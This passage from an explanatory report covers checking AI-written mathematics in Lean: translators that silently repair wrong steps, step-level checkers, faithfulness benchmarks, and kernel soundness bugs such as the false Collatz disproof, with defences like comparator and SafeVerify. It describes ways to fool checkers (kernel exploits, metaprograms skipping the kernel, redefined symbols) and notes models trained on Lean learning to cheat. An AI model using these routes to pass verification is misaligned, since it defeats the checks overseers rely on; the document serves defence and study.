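Buzzard writes that a Lean expert can usually tell quite easily whether a statement is right. This is much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, takes only a sentence or two to state in a textbook. A proposed Lean version relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects in the conjecture. An error in any relevant definition could change the conjecture.

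The classification of finite simple groups raises the same problem for a theorem that already has a formal proof. Groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that AI agents had written a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. If the kernel works correctly, people can trust the theorem without reading the proof, but someone still has to read the statement. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and in November 2026 he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

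People had anticipated this. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a human-written statement in an earlier version of Lean, without the proofs. In 2024, Johan Commelin argued in the Zulip Chat Archive that people should write the statement by hand even if AI wrote the proofs.

Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a wrong definition had left a finite simple group off the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But a valid proof could still exist if a definition were too broad. The list would then include groups that don't belong on it, and the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true. An entry that accidentally covered every simple group would even make the theorem trivial. A 43-million-line proof makes that very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller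 error of the same kind.

One could test the definitions by comparing them with independently written ones. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that they are simple and have the right number of elements. A Lean proof that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups would be good evidence that those 15 definitions are correct. The other 11 would have to be checked in some other way.

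## Can a formal check find the mistake in a model's own argument?

A formal check can find the mistake, but only if the translation into the formal language keeps it. A translator may repair a wrong step without saying so, as with the flawed proof about odd numbers, and the proof that Lean accepts then shows only that the statement is true.

### A correct proof from a wrong argument

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x ≥ −1. The written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. It also includes the false statement that both factors are nonnegative, although x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1.

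The team asked the model to turn this argument into a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A short version looks like this:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

Lean's verdict gives no hint that the original proof was wrong. To catch the error, someone has to state the wrong factorization as a separate claim, which Lean can then refute by trying x = 0:

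```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
```

A Lean proof can also depart from a correct argument, as with the inequality that Lean proved by trying every case. When the team supplied a valid proof about symmetric matrices that began with a change of basis, the model's Lean proof skipped that step and took a more direct route.

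Bastounis and colleagues blame the usual procedure, in which a model keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. No step compares the Lean proof with the written one. If the written argument is wrong, Lean will never accept a faithful translation, so the procedure can succeed only if the model finds a different proof.

### Checking one step at a time

Much as VeriCoT did with Z3, a step-level checker turns each step of a solution into a small theorem, with the earlier lines it uses as premises. A prover then tries to prove each theorem and, in some systems, its negation. The wrong proof above has two steps:

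1. For every real x, x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
2. If x ≥ −1, then (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0.

Both are false at x = 0, so the checker should refute both. But the result for the second step depends on how the translator writes it. Suppose the translator fixes one value of x, takes the equation from step 1 as a premise, and makes x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 the conclusion. The equation holds only at x = 1 and x = −1, where the polynomial is 0, so the second step is provable even though its reasoning is wrong. If a step fails, a pass for any later step that relies on it is little evidence that the later step is sound.

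The system in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) translates solutions into a simple formal language close to ordinary mathematical notation. A language model then judges each step with help from SymPy and Z3. Zhou and Zhang found that steps almost never depend directly on more than four earlier statements, so the system reads at most about 80 statements to check 20 steps. A checker that rereads everything up to each step would read 1 + 2 + ··· + 20 = 210.

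On MATH-500, the system correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 92.4% to 95.7% of the time, depending on which model had written the solutions. A language model without the tools scored 87.9% to 90.6%. These scores are less impressive given that the models had solved 79.3% to 89.5% of the problems. If solutions with right answers contained no errors, a checker that approved everything would have scored in that same range.

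The team also tried translating whole solutions into Rocq, but this method scored only 2.2% to 6.8%. Rejecting every solution would have scored higher, so the team probably counted failed translations as wrong verdicts. All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier.

*Safe* uses Lean to check a model's argument step by step and records one of four outcomes for each step: the step needs no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover found no proof. In a test on 43,652 steps written by Llama 3.1, GPT-4o translated about 71% into valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81% of those. Another model rated about 19% of the Lean statements as poor matches for their steps.

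Steps the prover could prove came from solutions with the right final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps it couldn't prove. A correct step can appear in a solution that goes wrong later, so these figures don't measure how often the verdicts on individual steps were right. But they suggest that one failed proof is weak evidence against a solution.

*Safe* therefore uses a small neural network to score the whole sequence of outcomes, rather than rejecting a solution because of one failure. It combines this score with that of a reward model, a language model trained to rate reasoning written in prose. The table shows how often each method picked a right answer from five solutions to a MATH-500 problem.

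| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Lean outcomes alone | Reward model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 55.1% | 58.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.9% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.4% |

The Lean outcomes added something to the reward model, but only 1.9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 0.6 for GPT-4o.

*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-level checker for students' proofs. It translates each sentence of a proof into one Lean tactic and compiles the result. If Lean reports only that something remains to be proved, the checker moves on to the next sentence. If Lean reports any other error, the checker marks the sentence as the student's mistake.

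Suppose a student proving a + b = b + a by induction has reduced the last case to (a + d) + 1 = (d + a) + 1, and then declares the two sides equal without using the induction hypothesis, a + d = d + a. A tactic that only checks whether the two sides are the same will fail, which exposes the gap. A stronger tactic might fill the gap on its own. The team left out proofs that used `simp`, Lean's general simplifier, because it can sometimes finish complicated goals by itself.

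The team tested the system on 150 correct proofs and 146 proofs with a missing step. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and gave the model a reference solution to each problem. It translated 56.8% of the steps in the correct proofs faithfully, but only 18.0% of those proofs were faithful throughout. For 30.1% of the incorrect proofs, the model translated everything before the mistake faithfully and Lean then reported an error at the mistake. Translating the whole proof at once worked better for correct proofs (26.7%) and worse for incorrect ones (21.9%).

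A Lean error can also come from a bad translation, and the system would then mark a student's correct step as wrong. Two graduate students rated the system's feedback on 21 incorrect proofs, all of which it had translated successfully. They rated its hints as more accurate than those of the same model without Lean (3.7 against 3.1 out of 5), but rated its descriptions of the mistakes as no more accurate (3.4 for both).

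### How often does a translator repair the mistake?

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FaithformBench* by introducing errors into correct steps. They took 12,784 steps from 1,179 solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, and GPT-5.2 made a small change to each step to make it false. Three language models judged that 97.8% of these changes worked, and human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments on a sample.

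Eight systems translated both versions of every step into Lean statements, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove each statement and its negation. A faithful translation of a correct step is true, and a faithful translation of a spoiled step is false. A translation can fail in three ways:

- **Error induction:** a correct step becomes a false statement.
- **Silent correction:** a wrong step becomes a true statement.
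- **Semantic drift:** the statement is true or false as it should be, but means something else.

The test can't detect semantic drift, because a translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every correct step and 0 = 1 for every wrong one would get a perfect score.

If there are N correct steps and N spoiled copies, the team's three basic measures are:

- **FNR** (false negative rate): the number of correct steps whose translations the prover refuted, divided by N.
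- **FPR** (false positive rate): the number of spoiled steps whose translations the prover proved, divided by N.
- **AFFR** (autoformalisation failure rate): the number of steps of either kind for which the translator produced no valid Lean statement, divided by 2N.

The team combines them into an "unfaithfulness lower bound":

UFLB = FNR/2 + FPR/2 + AFFR.

FNR and FPR each cover half of the 2N inputs, so each counts half. For example, with invented numbers, suppose a translator receives 1,000 correct steps and 1,000 spoiled copies. The prover refutes 40 translations of correct steps and proves 300 translations of spoiled ones. The translator produces no valid Lean for 30 correct steps and 50 spoiled ones. Then FNR is 4%, FPR is 30% and AFFR is 80/2,000 = 4%, so

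UFLB = 2% + 15% + 4% = 21%.

Counting the failures directly gives the same result: (40 + 300 + 80)/2,000 = 21%.

The true rate of unfaithful translations may be higher, because the UFLB doesn't count semantic drift or statements that the prover could neither prove nor refute. The UFLB also depends on the labels being right. Some spoiled steps may still be true, but excluding the ones the judges doubted changed no system's score by more than 0.01.

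The false positive rate (FPR) matters more than the combined score for finding mistakes. The translator in the example looks good on correct steps, but at least 30% of wrong steps would pass the check.

Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, four of the eight systems, were small models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean, and all four silently corrected many of the spoiled steps. Goedel was the best of them on correct steps and had the lowest UFLB, but it had the highest FPR on the three hardest of the four datasets.

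One step assumed 3ˣ = 5, and a simple rule, rather than GPT-5.2, spoiled it by changing the number 45 to 51. Kimina translated the spoiled version with x as a natural number. No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from the assumption. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly made x a real number.

The other four models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, were general-purpose and silently corrected far fewer steps. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower UFLB than Goedel on every dataset, mainly because their FPR was lower.

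Cornish and colleagues think training explains the difference. Developers train specialized translators to produce correct Lean, so a translator may learn to produce a provable statement even when the original is false. General models have had less of this training, but they are also much larger, and the test doesn't separate the effects of size and training.

The team retested the specialized translators using only steps spoiled by simple rules, such as changing a number or swapping + and −. The ranking stayed the same. On the harder datasets, the share of spoiled steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points, perhaps because these cruder errors were easier to notice and fix.

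### Whole proofs are harder to keep faithful

General models do much worse when they translate a theorem and its proof together. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to problems and their written proofs, changing a number or symbol, or deleting the justification for a step but keeping its conclusion. A language model then classified each Lean translation as keeping the edit or restoring the original. The table shows how often seven systems kept edits to the proofs of miniF2F problems, excluding translations the model couldn't classify.

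| System | Changed number | Changed symbol | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 3.6% | 42.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

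ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the only two systems built to translate proofs, kept the altered numbers and symbols most often, but they still restored the originals more than half the time. In one case, the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge translated this as 2². The smallest Kimina model's 42.6% in the last column is misleading because the model had left the proof empty in most of those cases.

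Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most faithful translators in *FaithformBench*, yet here it undid over 90% of the changed numbers and symbols. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In *FaithformBench*, it translated one step at a time and didn't have to prove anything. Here it received the whole problem and proof, with instructions to write Lean that compiles. It could work out the correct version, and keeping the error would usually have stopped the proof from compiling.

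Gemini may also have recognized the problems, since it undid most edits to the problem statements too. Gui and colleagues suggest that prompts explicitly asking a model to preserve errors and gaps might help, but they didn't test any.

### What Lean checked in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The same kind of mismatch appears in research mathematics. OpenAI has published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", or stop being smooth, after a finite time. It released a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they differ.

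One lemma in the paper concerns the equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative in a fixed direction and F is a known function that is periodic in two variables. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k, a pair of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves shrinks at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Solving for φ can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|^m. The result shrinks like

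|k|^(−(m+4) + 1 + m) = |k|^−3.

In two dimensions, the sum converges if the power of |k| is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a fifth and gets |k|^−4. The paper's estimate therefore seems right, but the Lean theorem is weaker.

In a later step, the paper and the Lean proof use different methods to bound a term involving the pressure difference between two solutions, and they get different estimates. The paper's bound depends only on the local size of the velocity difference. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, because the proof uses an inequality involving its derivative.

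Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. If the final formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the kernel has checked everything needed to establish it, even if the intermediate lemmas differ from the paper's. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with m + 4 derivatives can't rely on this Lean theorem for it, and a referee still has to read the written proof to judge whether it is sound.

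### Could a translator always be faithful?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses definitions of objects that may not exist. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if such an n exists.

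Lean may accept a translation even when it doesn't. In a simplified version of the team's example, the equation is x + y = m:

```lean
noncomputable def n : ℕ := sInf {m : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ m}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n + 1)
example : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

Every m has the solution x = m, y = 0, so the set in the first line is empty and has no smallest member. Lean's `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set of natural numbers, so r equals 1 and Lean accepts the proof.

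A fully faithful translator would have to recognize when n doesn't exist. The team uses Matiyasevich's result on polynomial equations to show that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial with k ≥ 9. This would be impossible even with a device that could tell whether any given computer program eventually stops. The problem gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated.

The theorem rules out a translator that always decides correctly, but it is still possible to build a cautious one that requires a proof that n exists before using it, and reports that it can't translate the passage if it finds none. The theorem also doesn't show how often translators make mistakes in ordinary mathematics, where authors usually prove that the objects they define exist.

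### Checking steps without a proof assistant

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the step-by-step structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary mathematical language. A language model rewrites a proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the other modules it relies on are correct. A final call to the model selects the reported problems that matter.

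In one example, a solution to an olympiad problem showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. This mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but the module placed the earlier result beside the argument that misused it, and the model caught the error.

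The team compared the method with asking the same model to check the original proof directly. On 200 AI-written solutions to contest problems, both approaches found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but using the modules gave 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

Research papers were much harder. The team collected 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors, although the modular method found more of them. In 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, referees had identified only 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modular method found 66% of these and direct checking found 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of the problems each method reported were real.

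This approach works for mathematics that Mathlib can't yet express, but a language model makes every judgment, so a proof that passes may still be wrong. The rewriting step can also fix a mistake and so hide it from the check, as a translation into Lean can. To reduce this risk, the model compares the modules with the original proof and corrects any differences before checking the modules. On the contest problems, the method did worse without that comparison.

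## Can the proof checker itself be fooled?

A proof checker can be fooled. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of a famous open conjecture because the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. Even when the formal statement is right, the checker's verdict depends on the axioms, the kernel, the software that runs the kernel and the hardware. Ordinary proofs are very unlikely to run into a bug like this, but AI models have become good at finding such bugs.

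### Why one bad proof is enough

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. People who look for these bugs in Lean usually try to prove `False`, a proposition that should have no proof, because every other proposition follows from it.

Suppose someone has proved both P and "not P". From P, it follows that "P or Fermat's Last Theorem" is true. But P is false, so the other half must be the true one. The argument uses nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem, so any other claim could take its place, including 2 + 2 = 5. Lean needs one line for this:

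```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (h₁ : P) (h₂ : ¬P) : Q := absurd h₁ h₂
```

A formal statement with contradictory conditions is provable for the same reason, but the contradiction affects only that theorem. A soundness bug lets someone prove `False` with no conditions, and from that, any statement. Even so, a theorem in Mathlib is in doubt only if its proof, or one it relies on, uses the bug.

### What a verdict depends on

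Trusting a proof checker starts with trusting its logic. Hales explains that type theory, on which Lean is based, began as a response to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, and that it makes such a definition a syntax error. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when standard set theory with one added assumption is. The assumption, which few mathematicians would worry about, is that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sizes. Bresolin and Mamino also prove that Lean's logic and this extended set theory have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

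An author can also add axioms, and a false axiom does as much harm as a soundness bug. Lean's three standard axioms are `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Classical.choice` (one can pick an element from any nonempty type) and `Quot.sound` (related elements become equal in the quotient). `#print axioms` shows any others that a proof uses.

The kernel is a program, so it can contain bugs even if the logic it implements is sound. It also needs a compiler, which turns it into machine code, and a runtime, which manages memory and does arithmetic on large numbers.

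Some proofs rely on the compiler more directly. The kernel can be slow at long calculations, so a tactic called `native_decide` runs compiled code and has Lean accept the result as an axiom. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how this can fail. For a certain extreme input, Lean's logical definition of a text function returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole original string. Together, these results prove that an empty string equals a nonempty one. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction in a few lines, and the editor showed its usual signs that the proof had succeeded.

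This wasn't a kernel bug, and `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom with `native_decide` in its name. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

Finally, a computer memory error could in principle make the checker accept an invalid proof, although an accidental error is much more likely to crash the program or make it reject a valid proof. Running the check again on a different machine makes this risk tiny.

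### The bugs of 2026

Soundness bugs are not new. Coq's developers have long kept a public list of critical bugs in its stable releases, going back to version 8.0. In 2026, AI models began to find soundness bugs quickly. Claude helped find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, as Coq is now called.

OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* records another Rocq bug. Rocq sorts types into levels, called universes, to prevent paradoxes like Russell's. An author can turn off the universe check inside a module, and Rocq should turn it back on when the module ends. Rocq restored the main setting but left a second copy of it off, so it reported that the check was on while the kernel accepted terms that broke the rules. The resulting proof of `False` uses no axioms.

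Lean had two soundness bugs within a week. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and a release on July 22 fixed it. The second allowed the false disproof.

The disproof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof, with no `sorry`, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a separately written kernel that many people use as a second check.

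De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs. The bug in Lean's kernel involved nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel first builds a simpler auxiliary type. If none of the original type's data used a parameter, the kernel dropped that parameter and never checked what the author had put there. An author could therefore put an invalid expression there and use it to derive `False`.

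Nanoda did check that position, but the version in use was a week old and had its own bug. It didn't check one of the names in an expression that extracts a component from a larger structure. The false proof contained an expression of this kind in the position that Lean's kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

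On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix ready one hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug worked even against comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, and advised users to update nanoda as well.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. This led to fixes for six more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes three as soundness problems, one as a possible soundness problem, and two as neither. Only one of the six could get a false proof past comparator, and only if the user hadn't turned on a second kernel. De Moura says Nanoda had none of the six mistakes.

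### What each defence catches

The simplest checks catch honest mistakes. The Lean community's checklist *Did you prove it?* tells authors to make sure the project compiles and the file with the main theorem is included in the build. Otherwise the project can build without errors even though Lean has never checked the proof. It also tells authors to run `#print axioms`. Rocq has similar tools. A post on its forum, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, recommends automatic checks that fail if a project contains `Admitted`, Rocq's version of `sorry`, or any axiom outside an approved list.

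These checks aren't enough to catch code written to deceive. Lean files can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean reads the file. Mathematicians use them to create tactics and notation, but a metaprogram can also add a theorem to Lean's records without sending its proof to the kernel. The editor and the axiom list may then show nothing unusual. `lean4checker` catches this by sending every stored theorem through the kernel.

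Misleading a reader doesn't require a metaprogram. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute shows how two lines of Lean can make the plus sign stand for multiplication. Lean then accepts a theorem that reads 1 + 0 = 0, because 1 × 0 is 0. The proof is valid for the theorem the kernel received, so neither `lean4checker` nor the axiom list reveals a problem.

To catch this, the checker needs a trusted copy of the statement. The *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, describes a tool that compares the user's own compiled file, which has `sorry` in place of the proofs, with the compiled submission. SafeVerify runs both through the kernel again, checks that each theorem has the same name and statement in both, and rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. In Rute's example, the two plus signs refer to different operations, so the statements don't match. SafeVerify also rejects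 proofs that use `native_decide`, since these give the kernel no proof to check. The official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam contest, has used SafeVerify for some submissions.

However, SafeVerify starts from compiled files, and compiling a Lean file runs its metaprograms, which could change other files on the computer, including the trusted statement. For the same reason, Kevin Buzzard ran Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, which limits what a program can read and change. He notes on Xena that AI-written code could in theory delete all of a user's files.

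Comparator combines the sandbox with the other checks. To use it for the theorem about odd numbers, the user would write a "challenge" file:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_odds (x y : ℤ) (hx : Odd x) (hy : Odd y) :
    Even (x + y) := by
  sorry
```

The model supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool then does the following:

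1. It compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the results as plain data.
2. It checks that the statements match, along with every definition they use.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through nanoda.

The export matters because it contains no code that could run outside the sandbox. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since compiling it could have altered the challenge file.

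| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the editor | Finds gaps in this theorem's proof | A `sorry` in an earlier lemma |
| `#print axioms` | Finds every `sorry`, extra axiom and compiled shortcut | A theorem that skipped the kernel |
| `lean4checker` | Sends every stored theorem through the kernel | A statement with redefined symbols |
| SafeVerify | Compares the statement with a trusted copy | An attack during compilation |
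| Comparator | Compiles in a sandbox and checks exported data | A bug in Lean's kernel |
| Comparator with nanoda | Requires two kernels to agree | Bugs in both kernels, or a way out of the sandbox |

None of these tools can check whether the trusted statement means what the user intended. When the solution has to fill in an answer, comparator also can't check whether that answer merely repeats the question, as in the x² = 4 example, so a person or another program has to.

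### Kernels with a proof of their own

Comparing kernels works best when they were written independently, because a kernel based on another's design can share its bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a complete Lean kernel written in Lean, which could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official one. But its treatment of inductive types follows the official code closely, and it had the same bug that the Collatz disproof used.

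Another approach is to prove that a kernel never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro's project aims to do this, but the proof didn't yet cover inductive types in July 2026. De Moura writes that trying to finish that part would have exposed the bug.

Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO looked for a faster approach. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that his first kernel justified every step in set theory as it checked a proof. It handled a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. His next kernel, con-leche, instead has a single proof that covers the whole program. That proof has to be done only once, so it adds no work when the kernel checks a theorem. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

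De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche is "consistent" in the sense that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each Lean type stands for a set, and each term of that type stands for a member of that set. A proposition is also a type, and its proofs are its terms. `False` stands for the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the proof would have to stand for a member of the empty set, which has no members.

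The guarantee assumes that the set theory behind the model is free of contradictions. It also relies on the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, but a soundness bug in that kernel would affect the guarantee only if the proof happened to use that bug.

The compiler and runtime are a bigger gap, because a correct program can still go wrong if its compiler has a bug. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions in the same way, so agreement between them is strong evidence that neither compiler caused an error.

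Verification hasn't made checking slower. On all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads. Lean has included both new kernels since version 4.35.0 in October, along with nanoda and Carneiro's kernel. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. `lake check --paranoid` uses all the kernels, and also runs a version of the official one that stops if it detects memory corruption. De Moura warns that checking with external kernels doesn't yet scale to the largest AI-written projects, some of which have tens of millions of lines.

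### Is a separate check worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean has the wrong design. Lean stores a complete proof term for each theorem so that other programs can check it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that this is unnecessary. In Isabelle and the related HOL systems, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's rules of inference can create. A tactic can produce a theorem only by calling these rules, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof.

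Paulson also argues that systems with stored proofs tend to have larger kernels. HOL systems construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few basic principles. This is tedious, but a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build such features into the kernel, and that is where several of their bugs have been. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

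Paulson writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only to find that it won't start either. The independent checker Nanoda also missed the Collatz error.

De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same case. The false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. He also opposes calls to restrict metaprogramming, because someone who wants to submit a false proof can write Lean's stored files directly or tamper with its memory. The kernel must therefore reject bad input by itself, in a separate process. Stored proof terms make that separation possible.

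Paulson has a good case about kernel size, because the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature that HOL systems keep outside the kernel. Breitner thinks the theory of nested inductive types was always plausible, but agrees that their complicated bookkeeping made programming mistakes more likely.

His case against independent checkers is weaker than it was when he published it on July 30. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had none of the mistakes found in the search with OpenAI, so using it as a second kernel would have stopped a false proof that relied on one of them. There is still no example of a checker catching a false proof submitted in earnest, but such proofs have been so rare that this is weak evidence either way. Con-leche also weakens the link between stored proofs and risky kernels, since it accepts Lean's stored proofs and has a proof of consistency, as Candle does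 for HOL Light.

### How likely is this in ordinary use?

The risk is very small for someone who writes a proof with ordinary tactics. Lean's front end translates and checks a definition before it reaches the kernel, and it rejects the invalid expression that the Collatz disproof needed. Reaching the bug required a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel, which nobody is likely to write by accident. De Moura reports that the mistakes found in the search with OpenAI can also be reached only by bypassing the front end in this way.

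A model could fool the checker on purpose, so the same reassurance doesn't fully apply to AI-written proofs. The Lean Language Reference counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends always checking them with comparator. But in December 2026, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. In one of the tests described earlier, more than a quarter of the translations that compiled failed to match the textbook. A false certificate from a current model is therefore far more likely to come from a wrong statement than from a bug in the kernel.

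That could change as models improve. "This is going to keep happening," de Moura said of the Collatz exploit, in a comment reported by the security site Openwall (2026). *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool experts within a year. The proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it in public without anyone finding the flaw for 48 hours. Either a bug or a subtly wrong statement would count.

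Max is betting that it will happen, because developers train models on Lean proofs and such training has often taught models to cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and cheating, but thinks people will notice in time. An exploit usually needs unusual commands, which a reviewer can search for, and the exported proof is plain data that anyone can inspect safely. Any reviewer of the Collatz disproof could find the trick, and so could Claude. If a reviewer writes out the disproof's faulty definition as normal Lean code, Lean reports an error at once. Thomas worries more about an exploit hidden in a very large project, since a model can now produce 100 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

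## What does a failed check tell you, and can the model learn from the error message?

A failed check is usually weak evidence that a solution is wrong, because a bad translation or a weak prover can cause a failure even when the mathematics is right. The error message often helps a model repair its Lean code. It can also help the model find a mathematical mistake, but only if the failure is first traced to the mathematics.

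### What does a missing proof mean?

Here are two claims about real numbers, each with the same attempted proof:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  linarith
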